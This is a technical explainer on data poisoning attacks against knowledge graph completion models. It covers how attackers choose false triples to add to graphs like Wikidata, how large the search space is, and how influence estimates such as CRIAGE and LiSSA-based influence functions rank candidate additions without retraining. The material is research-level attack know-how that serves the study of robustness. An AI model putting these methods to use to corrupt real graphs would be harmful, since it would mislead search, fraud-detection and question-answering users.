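# Poisoning knowledge graph completion by adding false facts, and the problem of searching the possible additions

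## What is knowledge graph completion, and how can added facts poison it?

A knowledge graph is a set of facts, each linking two entities by a named relation and written as a triple (subject, relation, object), such as (Albert Einstein, profession, scientist). Search engines, recommendation systems and question-answering services use these graphs, and the large ones always have gaps. Knowledge graph completion, also called link prediction, is the task of predicting the missing facts from the recorded ones. Completion models learn from the graph itself, so a person who can add false facts to the graph can change what a model predicts the next time its owner trains it. This is called data poisoning, and researchers have studied it for completion models since 2019.

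*Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a fraud-detection graph whose entities are people and bank accounts. Karl owns Account42, Joe is a mobster, and nobody suspects Bob. The graph does not contain the triple (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe), but a model trained on the rest of the graph rates it as highly plausible, so the bank's investigators take an interest in Karl. An attacker who wants to divert their attention from Karl adds a few false triples that link him to Bob. After retraining, the model no longer predicts the link to Joe.

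In this example, (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe) is the target triple, the fact whose predicted plausibility the attacker wants to change. The false triples are called adversarial additions. An attacker could also remove genuine triples for the same purpose, and these removals are called adversarial deletions. A candidate addition is any triple missing from the graph that the attacker could insert.

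### Vectors and scores

Most models in this literature are embedding models, which represent every entity and every relation as a vector (a list of numbers) learned from the graph. A scoring function combines the three vectors of a triple into a number, and a higher number means a more plausible triple. The models differ mainly in their scoring functions.

TransE treats a relation as a movement that should carry the subject to the object. Its score is the distance by which the movement misses, with a minus sign in front:

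score(s, r, o) = −‖s + r − o‖

DistMult multiplies the three vectors position by position and adds up the products:

score(s, r, o) = s₁r₁o₁ + s₂r₂o₂ + …

Two dimensions are enough to see both at work. Let Karl be (1, 1), affiliated_with (1, 2), Joe (2, 2) and Bob (−1, −1). Under TransE, Karl plus affiliated_with lands on (2, 3). Joe lies at distance 1 from that point and Bob at distance 5, so the triple with Joe scores −1 and the triple with Bob scores −5. Under DistMult, Joe gets 1·1·2 + 1·2·2 = 6 and Bob gets 1·1·(−1) + 1·2·(−1) = −3. Both formulas prefer Joe. (In practice each model learns its own vectors, and longer ones: 200 numbers for nearly all the models that Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) trained for a second paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*.)

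DistMult gives the reversed triple, (Joe, affiliated_with, Karl), the same score of 6, because the order of multiplication makes no difference. TransE gives it −3.6. Ignoring direction does no harm for a relation like affiliated_with, but it is wrong for owns, since accounts do not own people. ComplEx fixes this by using complex numbers and taking the conjugate of the object's vector, so that the two directions can receive different scores. ConvE arranges the subject and relation vectors in a grid, runs a small convolutional network over it, and multiplies the output with the object's vector. Researchers usually call DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE multiplicative models and TransE an additive one. The difference matters because some attacks work only against one family.

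A trained model can also learn regularities between relations, known as inference patterns. If the graph contains (Account42, is_owned_by, Karl), a model that has learned that owns is the inverse of is_owned_by will rate (Karl, owns, Account42) highly even if nobody recorded it. Symmetry (if Karl is affiliated with Joe, Joe is affiliated with Karl) and composition (two links in a chain imply a third) work the same way. Because completion depends on these patterns, a false triple about one thing can change the prediction about another.

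### Training, and what an extra triple does to it

A knowledge graph contains only facts that somebody took to be true, and a model trained only on these could score every triple highly. Training therefore also needs false triples for contrast. The standard method is to replace one entity in a triple from the graph, which turns (Karl, owns, Account42) into synthetic negatives such as (Bob, owns, Account42) and (Karl, owns, Account17). Because the graph is incomplete, a few of these may well be true, but most are false.

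The loss is the quantity that training reduces. *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) uses binary cross-entropy, which first converts each score x into a probability σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). A recorded triple then adds −ln σ(x) to the loss, and a negative adds −ln(1 − σ(x)). For example, a recorded triple with a score of 6 has a probability of 0.998 and adds only 0.002, while a synthetic negative with a score of 3 has a probability of 0.953 and adds 3.05. Gradient descent, which moves all the numbers a little at a time in the direction that lowers the total loss, will therefore mainly lower that negative's score at first. Other studies use other losses, but they also raise the scores of recorded triples and lower those of synthetic negatives.

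An attacker can exploit the fact that Karl has only one vector, which every triple that mentions Karl affects, including false ones. Suppose a few additions move Karl from (1, 1) to (−1, −2) and leave the other vectors where they were. Under TransE, Karl plus affiliated_with is now (0, 0), which is 2.8 from Joe and only 1.4 from Bob. Bob now ranks above Joe, although the attacker never changed the target triple. In a real retraining every vector moves at once, and the only exact way to learn the effect of an addition is to retrain the model with it. Since that is slow, attackers use influence estimates, which approximate the effect of one training triple on a prediction without retraining.

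### From scores to ranks

A raw score is hard to interpret on its own because different relations produce different ranges of scores, so researchers use ranks. To test whether a model can predict (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe), they hold the triple out of training, put each entity in the graph in Joe's place, score the resulting triples and record Joe's rank. They then repeat the process with each entity in Karl's place and record Karl's rank.

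Karl may have several affiliations, though. Suppose the graph already records one with Maria, and the model ranks Maria first and Joe second. It would be odd to penalize the model for ranking Maria first, since she is also a correct answer. The standard filtered setting therefore removes from the ranking every competing triple that already appears in the training, validation or test data, which moves Joe up to first.

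Two numbers summarise the ranks over many test facts. The mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of 1 divided by each rank, and Hits@1 is the share of facts whose correct answer comes first. For three facts whose correct answers rank 1, 4 and 10, MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.1)/3 = 0.45 and Hits@1 is 1/3, or 0.33. MRR is far more sensitive to changes at the top of the list than further down. If the first fact slips from rank 1 to rank 2, MRR drops from 0.45 to 0.28, but if the third slips from 10 to 20, it drops only to 0.43. An attacker who pushes a correct answer from first to second place therefore halves that fact's contribution to MRR.

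### Poisoning, and why somebody could do it

*Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019), the first study of the subject, distinguishes poisoning from evasion. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters its input at prediction time, for example by changing the pixels of an image. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes part of the training data, so the model is damaged before it receives any queries. Completion offers little room for evasion because the input is a query such as (Karl, affiliated_with, ?), which can't be altered slightly the way an image can.

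Poisoning requires access to the training data. For a bank's internal graph, that might take an insider, but open graphs accept edits from the public. Zhang and colleagues pointed to Freebase, which took contributions from individual users. In *Mind The Margins*, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues (2026) make the same point about DBpedia and Wikidata, which supply training data for many completion models and can be corrupted by vandalism and extraction errors.

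Wikidata, the structured database behind Wikipedia, has a well-documented problem with false edits. *Towards Vandalism Detection in Knowledge Bases* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2015) identified more than 100,000 cases of vandalism among Wikidata's 24 million manual revisions, or about one in 240. According to *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025), the database now receives around 10 edits a second, too many for human patrollers to check one by one. The same paper reports that after somebody vandalised the entry for Bulgaria in 2017, iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem got "Despacito".

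Insertions may attract less notice than removals. In their data, editors reverted 11% of the revisions that inserted something and 35% of those that removed something. Both percentages are too high as estimates for Wikidata as a whole, because the researchers kept every reverted revision but only a sample of the rest. That sampling should not change which kind of edit is reverted more often. The difference could arise because insertions are more often honest or because they are harder to catch, and these data can't distinguish between the two.

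Vandals who write "Despacito" are not choosing facts to influence a model, but some editors do have specific targets. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists*, traced nine accounts that edited pages connected to five swing districts during the US midterm campaign. One account deleted a passage calling a candidate in Arizona a moderate Democrat. These edits changed Wikipedia's prose, not Wikidata's triples, and no completion model was involved. But they show people coordinating false or slanted edits to an open source over weeks, with particular subjects in mind, which is most of what a poisoning attack requires apart from the mathematics.

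The consequences would depend on which systems use the graph. The survey *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo, 2024) lists wrong answers from question-answering systems and recommendations that unfairly promote certain items. *RAG Safety* (2025) raises the same concern about language models that look facts up in a knowledge graph before they answer.

### The usual threat model

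A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Most work on completion models concerns targeted attacks, where the attacker cares only about particular triples. The attacker usually wants to make a true but unrecorded fact look implausible, as with Karl and Joe, but the same methods can make a false one look plausible. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model worse overall. Targeted attacks typically use one to a few dozen edits per target, whereas Memariani and colleagues, who measured the effect of edits on overall performance, changed between 2% and 10% of the training triples, or 5,400 to 27,000 edits on FB15k-237, a common test graph.

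An attacker who has the model's parameters, including all the learned vectors, is called white-box, and one without them is called black-box. Both 2021 papers by Bhardwaj's group assume white-box access, which suits a study of worst-case damage, but a person editing Wikidata would rarely have such access. Memariani and colleagues also tried a setting in which the attacker cannot see even the target model's scores and uses several other models as substitutes.

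Even with white-box access, the attacker may change only the training graph and may not edit the learned vectors directly. Four further rules are common.

- **A budget.** Zhang and colleagues define it as the number of edits per target triple, and they allowed 6 or 8 additions near the target, depending on the graph. Bhardwaj and colleagues, in the paper on instance attribution, allow one.
- **The neighbourhood.** Edits must share an entity with the target triple. For the fraud example that means triples with Karl or Joe in them. *LLMAtKGE*, an attack from 2025 that uses language models, has the same notion of neighbouring triples. Pezeshkpour and colleagues are stricter and consider only triples with the same object, so their attacker could write about Joe but not about Karl.
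- **No new entities.** The attacker must build false triples from the people, accounts and relations already in the graph, and cannot invent a cousin for Karl.
- **No decoys as edits.** Many attacks work by choosing a decoy triple, a false competitor such as (Karl, affiliated_with, Bob), and trying to lift it above the target. The obvious way to lift it would be to add it to the graph, but the filtered setting would then drop it from the ranking, and Joe would keep his place.

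The last rule comes from how researchers evaluate attacks, and someone attacking a live graph could ignore it. The neighbourhood rule is better justified, because edits elsewhere in the graph affect the target only weakly. When Zhang and colleagues moved their additions one step away from the target's entities, the effects were smaller on most of the models they tried, even though they raised the limit to 20 or 60 additions per target. Even within the neighbourhood, there can be millions of candidate additions for a single target.

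### Measuring the damage

Nearly all the experiments follow the same protocol. The researchers train a model on the clean graph and pick target triples from the test data. They use the attack to select edits, apply the edits for all the targets together, and train a new model from scratch with the same settings. Then they compare the ranks of the target triples before and after. A control with the same number of random edits shows how much of the difference comes from how the attack selects edits.

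In the attribution paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran this control on 100 test triples that the clean model ranked first, so MRR started at 1.00. With DistMult on FB15k-237, adding one random triple per target, anywhere in the graph, lowered MRR to 0.66. The content of 100 random triples among 272,115 is unlikely to have caused that drop. The more likely cause is how the targets were selected. They were the triples that one particular trained model ranked first, and retraining changes the order of candidates with close scores. On the sparser graph WN18RR, the same control left MRR at 0.99. An attack with a reported 35% drop on FB15k-237 may therefore have achieved almost nothing, and its effect should be measured as the gap between its result and the control's.

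Comparing percentages between papers is also risky because the papers choose their targets differently. The clean DistMult model in that study had an MRR of 0.34 on FB15k-237 and 0.48 on WN18RR over the whole test set. The paper on inference patterns used targets ranked in the top ten, for which its clean DistMult model had MRRs of 0.61 and 0.90. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 test facts at random, and their TransE model on FB15k had an MRR of 0.26 before poisoning.

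Three benchmark graphs come up often. WN18RR comes from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and its entities are word meanings. FB15k-237 is a subset of Freebase, and YAGO3-10 is a subset of YAGO, which draws largely on Wikipedia.

| Graph | Entities | Relations | Training triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | 40,559 | 11 | 86,835 |
| FB15k-237 | 14,505 | 237 | 272,115 |
| YAGO3-10 | 123,170 | 37 | 1,079,040 |

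The first two rows follow Bhardwaj's group, who left out test triples containing entities that never occur in training, so that no edit could introduce a new entity. Other papers count 40,943 and 14,541 entities for the same graphs. The 2019 studies used the older versions, WN18 and FB15k. WN18 contains pairs of inverse relations, which make many of its missing facts easy to guess. Its successor, WN18RR, does not contain these pairs.

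The graphs differ most in density. Memariani and colleagues count about 4.5 occurrences per entity on average in WN18RR and about 43 in FB15k-237. An added triple about Karl is a much larger part of what the model learns about him if he already appears in four triples than if he appears in forty.

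## How many facts could be added, and why can they not all be tried?

If the attacker in the fraud example adds one false triple with Karl as its subject, the relation can be any relation in the graph and the object can be any entity. In a graph with |E| entities and |R| relations, there are therefore |E| × |R| possible additions. For a graph the size of FB15k-237, that is 14,505 × 237 = 3,437,685.

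The number of candidate additions is slightly smaller than that. The graph already contains some of these triples (the average entity in FB15k-237 is the subject of 19 triples), and the rule against decoys excludes up to 14,505 more, those that combine Karl with affiliated_with. The two groups together make up less than half a percent of the total, so researchers usually quote the full product.

Karl can also be the object of the false triple, and the usual neighbourhood rule allows triples about Joe as well. Counting each triple once, there are 13.7 million possible triples with Karl or Joe as subject or object. Without the rule, the attacker can choose any subject, relation and object, and the number rises to |E|² × |R|, or about 50 billion.

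| Graph | One entity in one position | Both target entities, either position | Whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | 446,149 | 1.8 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| FB15k-237 | 3,437,685 | 13.7 million | 5.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| YAGO3-10 | 4,557,290 | 18.2 million | 5.6 × 10¹¹ |

WN18RR has almost three times as many entities as FB15k-237 but far fewer candidate facts around a target, because it has only 11 relations. Real graphs can be much larger than these. Zhang and colleagues put Freebase at over 30 million entities and 1,345 relation types, which gives about 40 billion possible facts with one entity fixed as the subject or the object, nearly as many as all the possible facts in FB15k-237.

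An attacker could try to move the vector of the relation affiliated_with instead of Karl's. Zhang and colleagues decided against this because a relation takes part in many more facts than an entity. In FB15k-237, the average relation appears in about 1,150 training triples and the average entity in 38, so a few added facts should move an entity's vector much further than a relation's.

There are far fewer possible deletions, because an attacker can only delete triples that are already in the graph. The average entity appears in about 38 training triples in FB15k-237 and about 4 in WN18RR. (The figures of 43 and 4.5 given earlier are slightly higher, apparently because they include validation and test triples.) Popular entities appear in many more, but Bhardwaj and colleagues, in the paper on inference patterns, put the maximum for FB15k-237 in the thousands. Additions outnumber deletions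 by so much because these graphs are sparse. FB15k-237 contains about one in every 183,000 triples that its entities and relations could form.

All these figures are for a single edit. With a larger budget, the attacker has to choose a set of edits, and n candidates form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 3.44 million candidates with Karl as subject form 5.9 × 10¹² pairs and 6.8 × 10¹⁸ sets of three. With a budget of eight edits, which Zhang and colleagues allowed on FB15k, they would form about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sets.

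### The cost of judging each candidate

The time a search takes is the number of candidates multiplied by the time needed to judge each one. Pezeshkpour and colleagues note that retraining time grows at least in proportion to the size of the graph. An influence estimate can be many orders of magnitude faster. The table below uses one hour as a round figure for retraining and one microsecond for a very fast estimate, again for a graph the size of FB15k-237.

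| Edits to try | Number | At one hour each | At one microsecond each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions that mention one entity | 38 | 38 hours | under a millisecond |
| Single additions, one entity in one position | 3.44 million | 390 years | 3.4 seconds |
| Single additions anywhere | 5.0 × 10¹⁰ | 5.7 million years | 14 hours |
| Pairs of additions, one entity in one position | 5.9 × 10¹² | 670 million years | 68 days |
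| Sets of three, one entity in one position | 6.8 × 10¹⁸ | 770 trillion years | 210,000 years |

A thousand machines would cut the 390 years to about five months, though only for one target. Searching sets of three facts would still take far too long, even with the estimate that needs less compute.

Papers don't always separate the two difficulties. Pezeshkpour and colleagues list them separately but also call the space of possible facts "intractable to enumerate". Bhardwaj and colleagues' paper on instance attribution describes listing all candidate additions as "computationally intractable". For single additions near a target, that description is too strong. Listing 3.44 million triples is trivial, and so is scoring them with a model like DistMult, which needs about 400 multiplications per triple when its vectors have 200 numbers.

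Bhardwaj's group came close to a full enumeration. They had to implement the attack of Zhang and colleagues themselves to compare it with their own inference-pattern attacks. With DistMult on FB15k-237, they ran the older attack on 20% of the candidates, or nearly 690,000 for each of the two entities in a target. Across 3,342 targets, that came to about 4.6 billion candidates. Judging every candidate would have taken five times as long, which is inconvenient but feasible. With ConvE they used at most 0.3% of the candidates, presumably because its scores take longer to compute.

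The estimate that Pezeshkpour and colleagues proposed also takes more computation than a plain score. It uses a matrix with as many rows and columns as a vector has numbers, and inverting a 200 × 200 matrix takes roughly 8 million operations. Repeating this for all 4.56 million candidates on YAGO3-10 takes about 4 × 10¹³ operations. A GPU performing 10¹³ operations a second could in theory finish in a few seconds, but in practice it might need minutes. That delay is a problem for someone with thousands of targets, but not for an attacker with only one.

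Enumeration has a weakness that faster hardware can't fix. Among millions of candidates, the one with the highest estimated effect is likely to be overestimated, since a large error in the right direction can easily put a candidate at the top. An attacker who judges every candidate with a poor estimate may therefore do no better than one who judges a few with a good one. To guard against this, the attacker could retrain the model once for each of the ten or twenty candidates with the highest estimates, which would take less than a day at an hour each.

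### Choosing edits when the model will be retrained

The attacker's problem can be written as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. Let G be the clean graph, t the target triple, D the set of additions and M the budget. Let θ(G) stand for everything that the model learns from G, and let f(t; θ) be the score that a model with those parameters gives the target. The attacker wants to

maximise f(t; θ(G)) − f(t; θ(G ∪ D)) over all sets D of at most M candidate additions,

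where θ(G ∪ D) minimises the training loss on G ∪ D.

This is a bilevel optimisation problem. The attacker controls only the outer level, the choice of D. The model's owner solves the inner level by training, and every change to D changes the inner problem. *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, describes the poisoning of graph models in general as a bilevel problem.

*Stealthy Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on Knowledge Graphs* (Banerjee, Chu and colleagues, 2021) limits the attacker's risk of exposure instead of the number of edits, and lets the attacker add triples anywhere in the graph. It calls the computation needed to search all |E| × |R| × |E| triples "prohibitively high", so the attacker chooses a subject first, then a relation, then an object. For a graph the size of FB15k-237, this means comparing 14,505 + 237 + 14,505 = 29,247 options per addition instead of about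 50 billion triples. This shortcut depends on the attacker being able to tell how promising a subject is before choosing the relation and object.

Untargeted attacks have the same structure on a larger scale. *When Confidence Turns Against You*, by Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, measures damage as the drop in MRR over the whole test set after retraining. The attacker replaces existing triples with corrupted ones, and for a budget of 5,400 edits on FB15k-237, the number of possible choices has more than 11,000 digits. The paper calls searching all such subsets "computationally infeasible", which is accurate here whichever estimate the attacker uses.

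In the inner level of the formula, θ(G ∪ D) stands for a single set of trained vectors, but the loss of an embedding model is not convex, so training from different random starting points can end at different vectors and ranks. This variation probably explains much of the drop in the random control on FB15k-237 described earlier, and it means that one retraining per candidate would not be enough to measure a small effect. If the attacker averaged over ten retrainings per candidate, the 390 years would become 3,900.

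### Additions that work only together

Since nobody can try every set, attackers build sets by scoring single triples. Zhang and colleagues score each candidate separately and add the M candidates with the highest scores. This finds the best set if the effect of a set is the sum of the effects of its members. A greedy search adds the best single triple, scores the remaining candidates again with that triple in place, and then adds the next. With a budget of eight additions and 3.44 million candidates, this takes about 27.5 million evaluations, compared with 5 × 10⁴⁷ for trying every set. Nettack, a well-known attack on graphs with one kind of link, uses a greedy search.

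Both methods can miss triples that are useful only in combination. Suppose the fraud graph also contains companies, and the model has learned the composition rule that a person who works for a company is affiliated with the company's owner. The attacker could then add (Karl, works_for, Acme) and (Acme, owned_by, Bob) to make Bob a strong competitor of Joe. Either triple alone would have very little effect because the chain from Karl to Bob would be incomplete.

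Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of these triples alone lowers the target's score by 0.1, but the two together lower it by 2.0. Two unrelated candidates lower it by 0.5 and 0.4 alone, and by 0.9 together. A greedy search allowed to add two triples picks the 0.5 and then the 0.4, for a total of 0.9, and never tries the pair that would lower the score by 2.0. A search limited to the target's neighbourhood would also miss that pair, because the triple about Acme and Bob contains neither Karl nor Joe.

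It is unclear how often such pairs matter in practice. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested composition attacks that add two linked triples per decoy, and on FB15k-237 these did about as much damage as random additions. Strong pairs may be rare, or the attack may have chosen poor ones. They thought its choice of the middle entity (Acme, in the example) could be improved. When Zhang and colleagues attacked TransE on WN18, each further addition did less damage than the one before, and they concluded that the most valuable candidates were running out. But their method ranks candidates one at a time, so it would be unlikely to find a valuable pair even if there were many.

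Deletions can also interact. If five triples support the same prediction, removing one changes little because the other four remain, and the effect is large only after the attacker removes most of them. In the attribution paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues suspected that groups of triples support predictions this way in FB15k-237, but left the question for later work.

Banerjee and colleagues designed their search to account for interaction between added triples. Their attacker learns by trial and error and receives no reward until it has added the last triple of a set. They reasoned that a set with little effect halfway through could still cause a large drop once it is complete.

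### What has been proved about simpler graphs

Greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible effect if no edit reduces the attack's effect and no edit becomes more valuable after the attacker has made others. The second condition is submodularity. Zhou, Michalak and colleagues (2018) proved in *Attacking Similarity-Based Link Prediction in Social Networks* that both conditions hold for Katz similarity, a method of link prediction, when the attacker deletes links. The Katz similarity of two people counts the walks between them through the network and gives longer walks less weight. Deleting a link destroys every walk that uses it, so later deletions have fewer walks left to destroy.

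The guarantee doesn't hold for completion models that learn compositions. In the example above, (Acme, owned_by, Bob) is worth 0.1 on its own but 1.9 once the other triple is in the graph. Submodularity rules out such an increase.

Zhou and colleagues also proved that some versions of their problem are NP-hard. This means that a fast algorithm for every instance would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Their networks have a single kind of link, and a fixed formula predicts missing links, so there is no model to retrain. The attacker may only delete links. Their results depend on the formula and the number of targets:

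- **Local formulas**, such as the number of friends that two people have in common. Hiding one target link optimally takes only linear time, but hiding an arbitrary collection of targets is NP-hard.
- **Two global formulas**, the Katz similarity and one based on how long a random walk takes to get from one person to the other and back. Both are NP-hard even with a single target.

The proof for local formulas uses the vertex cover problem, which asks whether k nodes of a graph can touch every edge. Zhou and colleagues turn any such graph into a social network. Each node becomes a person, and an additional person, w, is friends with all of them. Each pair of people whose nodes shared an edge in the original graph forms a target link, and their only common friend is w. Deleting w's friendship with a person therefore hides every target involving that person. The attacker can hide all the targets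 with k deletions exactly when k nodes touch every edge, so a fast way to find the best attack would also solve vertex cover.

In this construction, a network built from 100 nodes has only 100 useful deletions. The problem is hard because their effects overlap, and it would remain hard even with few candidates. The same applies to deletions from a knowledge graph. An attacker who may remove 4 of 38 triples has 73,815 sets to choose from, and trying them all would take more than eight years at an hour of retraining per set.

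Two related papers prove similar results for other versions of the problem. *How to Hide One's Relationships from Link Prediction Algorithms* (Waniek, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) considers a person who rewires their own part of a social network to hide sensitive relationships, and proves that finding the best rewiring is NP-complete. The paper calls any attempt to find the best rewiring "futile", which overstates the result, because an algorithm may still solve many individual cases quickly. *Adversarial Robustness of Similarity-Based Link Prediction* (2019) proves a hardness result for the defender, who must choose which links to verify while an attacker deletes others.

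None of these theorems covers adding triples to a knowledge graph before somebody retrains an embedding model on it. The papers that propose such attacks don't prove hardness either, and argue that the search is difficult from the number of possible additions. For a single addition, that number cannot show that the problem is NP-hard, because |E| × |R| grows only polynomially with the size of the graph, even though retraining the model for every candidate would take centuries on FB15k-237. If the attacker tries every set of additions, the time grows exponentially with the budget, but a faster method might exist.

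The results for global formulas may be the closest parallel, because an added triple can also affect predictions far from where it was added, through the vectors that entities share. But this is only an analogy, and a proof for completion models would also have to account for the training process.

### Why gradient attacks on other graphs do not carry over

For graphs with one kind of link, an attacker can judge every possible edit at once. The graph is represented by an adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column per node that has a 1 where two nodes have a link and a 0 where they don't. The attacker treats these entries as continuous numbers and computes the gradient of the attack's objective with respect to all of them. The attacker then adds or removes the links whose entries have the largest gradients in the right direction. For a graph with 14,505 nodes, the matrix has 210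 million entries and takes up 0.84 GB at four bytes per entry.

A knowledge graph needs a separate matrix for each relation, and stacking them gives a three-dimensional table, or tensor, with |E| × |E| × |R| entries. Both 2021 papers by Bhardwaj's group give the tensor's size as the reason the older attacks do not scale to completion models. The tensor takes up about 200 GB for FB15k-237 and about 2.2 TB for YAGO3-10, not counting gradients. The GPUs Bhardwaj's group used had at most 32 GB of memory each.

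Size is a weaker objection if the attacker considers only additions near the target. The part of the tensor with Karl as subject has 3.44 million entries and takes up 14 MB, and all the entries that involve Karl or Joe fit in 55 MB. But the older methods still can't be applied directly. Zhang and colleagues point out that these methods assume a single type of link, and that some work only on models that can be rewritten as matrix factorisation, which is not true of every completion model.

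A graph neural network takes the adjacency matrix as an input when it makes a prediction, so the attacker can follow the gradient from the prediction back to the links. DistMult and TransE compute a score from three vectors without using the graph. An added triple can change that score only by changing the vectors the model learns, so the attacker needs a gradient that passes through training. To get it, the attacker can include a candidate triple in the training loss with a weight of zero and calculate how fast the target's score would change as the weight increased. Some influence estimates approximate this rate.

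## How can the effect of an added fact be estimated without retraining?

An attacker can estimate the effect of an added triple by working out roughly where retraining would move a few vectors from their current positions. The five methods researchers have used differ in how many vectors they allow to move and in whether they account for the rest of the training data, which limits that movement.

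### Choosing where the vector should go

Zhang and colleagues first work out how an entity's vector should move to lower the target fact's score. In the fraud example, the DistMult vectors are (1, 1) for Karl, (1, 2) for affiliated_with, (2, 2) for Joe and (−1, −1) for Bob. The gradient of the target's score with respect to Karl's vector is (2, 4), the position-by-position product of the vectors for affiliated_with and Joe. The score therefore falls fastest if Karl's vector moves in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.5, it moves by (−1, −2) to (0, −1), and the target's score drops from 6 to −4.

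The attacker then checks how much more plausible each candidate would become if Karl were already there. This is the perturbation benefit score:

benefit = λ₂ · f(Karl after the move, r′, o′) − λ₃ · f(Karl now, r′, o′)

Here r′ and o′ are the candidate's relation and object, and the attacker sets the weights λ₂ and λ₃. Suppose the graph has a relation works_with whose vector is (1, 1). The triple (Karl, works_with, Bob) scores −2 now and 1 after the move, so with both weights at 1 its benefit is 3. The triple (Karl, works_with, Joe) goes from 4 to −2, so its benefit is −6. Since training raises the scores of recorded triples, adding the first triple should move Karl's vector in the desired direction, and the second should move it the opposite way.

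The method assumes that only Karl's vector moves. Under DistMult with equal weights, the benefit is minus the step size times the dot product of two vectors, (2, 4) for the target and (−1, −1) for the triple with Bob. This product doesn't account for Karl's other triples, or for whether the model already scores the candidate as likely true, in which case adding it would change little. Leaving out the other triples would not affect the order of the candidates if those triples resisted movement equally in every direction, but they usually don't.

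The calculation takes little compute because each candidate needs only two scores. On a laptop, Zhang and colleagues needed an average of 3.36 seconds per target to choose additions, after random sampling had reduced the number of candidates. They tested the finished attacks but did not compare the benefit scores of individual candidates with the results of retraining.

### Calculating where the vector will settle

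CRIAGE, the attack by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, estimates how far adding a candidate would move a vector. It considers triples that share the target's object and assumes that only the object's vector, o, changes. Let z be the vector the model forms from the target's subject and relation (in DistMult, their position-by-position product), so that the target's score is z · o. Let z′ be the corresponding vector for the candidate, and φ the probability the model currently gives the candidate.

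1. When training on the clean graph ends, the gradient of the loss with respect to o is zero.
2. The candidate adds −ln σ(z′ · o) to the loss, and the gradient of this term is −(1 − φ)z′. If the model already believes the candidate, φ is close to 1 and the pull is weak.
3. After retraining, the gradient must be zero again. Let H be the Hessian of the clean loss with respect to o, the matrix of second derivatives that tells how fast the gradient changes as o moves. The candidate's own second derivative is φ(1 − φ)z′z′ᵀ. A Taylor expansion cut off after the first-order term then gives 0 ≈ −(1 − φ)z′ + [H + φ(1 − φ)z′z′ᵀ]Δo.
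4. Solving for the shift gives Δo ≈ (1 − φ)[H + φ(1 − φ)z′z′ᵀ]⁻¹z′, and the target's score changes by z · Δo.

As an example, let z = (1, 0), z′ = (−1, 0), φ = 0.2 and H = 2I. A probability of 0.2 corresponds to a candidate score of −1.39, so the first number in o and the target's score are both 1.39. The first entry of (1 − φ)z′ is −0.8, and the matching entry in the brackets is 2 + 0.16 = 2.16. The first number in o therefore changes by −0.8/2.16 = −0.37, and the target's score falls from 1.39 to about 1.02.

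If the clean loss is exactly quadratic around o, the true answer, found numerically, is 1.019, and the estimate before rounding is 1.016. If H were 20I, as for an object with roughly ten times as much other evidence, the score would fall by only 0.04.

The formula appears to need a new matrix inversion for every candidate, but a standard identity from linear algebra avoids this:

z · Δo = (1 − φ) zᵀH⁻¹z′ / [1 + φ(1 − φ) z′ᵀH⁻¹z′]

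H is the same for all candidates, so the attacker needs to invert it only once per target. With vectors of 200 numbers, each candidate then takes about 40,000 multiplications instead of 8 million operations. For the 4.56 million candidates on YAGO3-10, the total falls from about 4 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹¹. Scoring every candidate is then practical, although the published attack avoids it by using a trained decoder.

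Pezeshkpour and colleagues also derived versions of the estimate for triples that share the target's subject and for triples that link its subject and object by another relation, as well as a version for TransE. They tested only the version for triples that share the target's object, on DistMult and ConvE.

### Letting every vector move

Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics that Koh and Liang applied to machine learning in 2017, drop the assumption that only one vector changes. Let x be the candidate, g(x) the gradient of its loss with respect to all the model's parameters, g(t) the same for the target, and H the Hessian over all parameters. As the candidate's weight in the training loss rises from zero, the parameters change at the rate −H⁻¹g(x), and the target's loss changes at the rate

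−g(t)ᵀH⁻¹g(x).

A large positive value means that adding x would make the target less plausible.

The difficulty is the size of H. A DistMult model of FB15k-237 with 200 numbers per vector has about 2.9 million parameters, so H has 8.7 × 10¹² entries and would need about 35 TB, while CRIAGE's matrix has 40,000 entries. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried influence functions for comparison, they ran out of memory with more than 10 numbers per vector, even on very small graphs. They concluded the method was not feasible for real graphs.

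In 2021, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran it on WN18RR and FB15k-237 by never writing H out. Because H is symmetric, they could calculate v = H⁻¹g(t) once per target, after which each triple needs only the product g(x) · v. To find v, they used an algorithm called LiSSA, which starts from g(t) and repeats the step

new v = g(t) + v − Hv,

estimating Hv from a sample of the training data each time. With a single parameter, H = 0.5 and g = 1, the successive values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and they approach 2, which is 1/0.5. This took about as much computation as one pass through the training data for every target.

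The steps do not always converge. If H is −0.1, the values are 1, 2.1, 3.31 and keep growing without limit. Negative curvature can occur because the loss of an embedding model is not convex.

The loss has no curvature in some directions. In DistMult, doubling the first number in every entity vector and dividing the first number in every relation vector by four leaves all scores unchanged. For Karl, affiliated_with and Joe, the first product goes from 1 × 1 × 2 to 2 × 0.25 × 4, which is still 2. Because the loss is flat along that direction, H is singular at a minimum of the loss, meaning that it has no inverse. Regularisation, a penalty on large numbers in the vectors, can remove the flatness.

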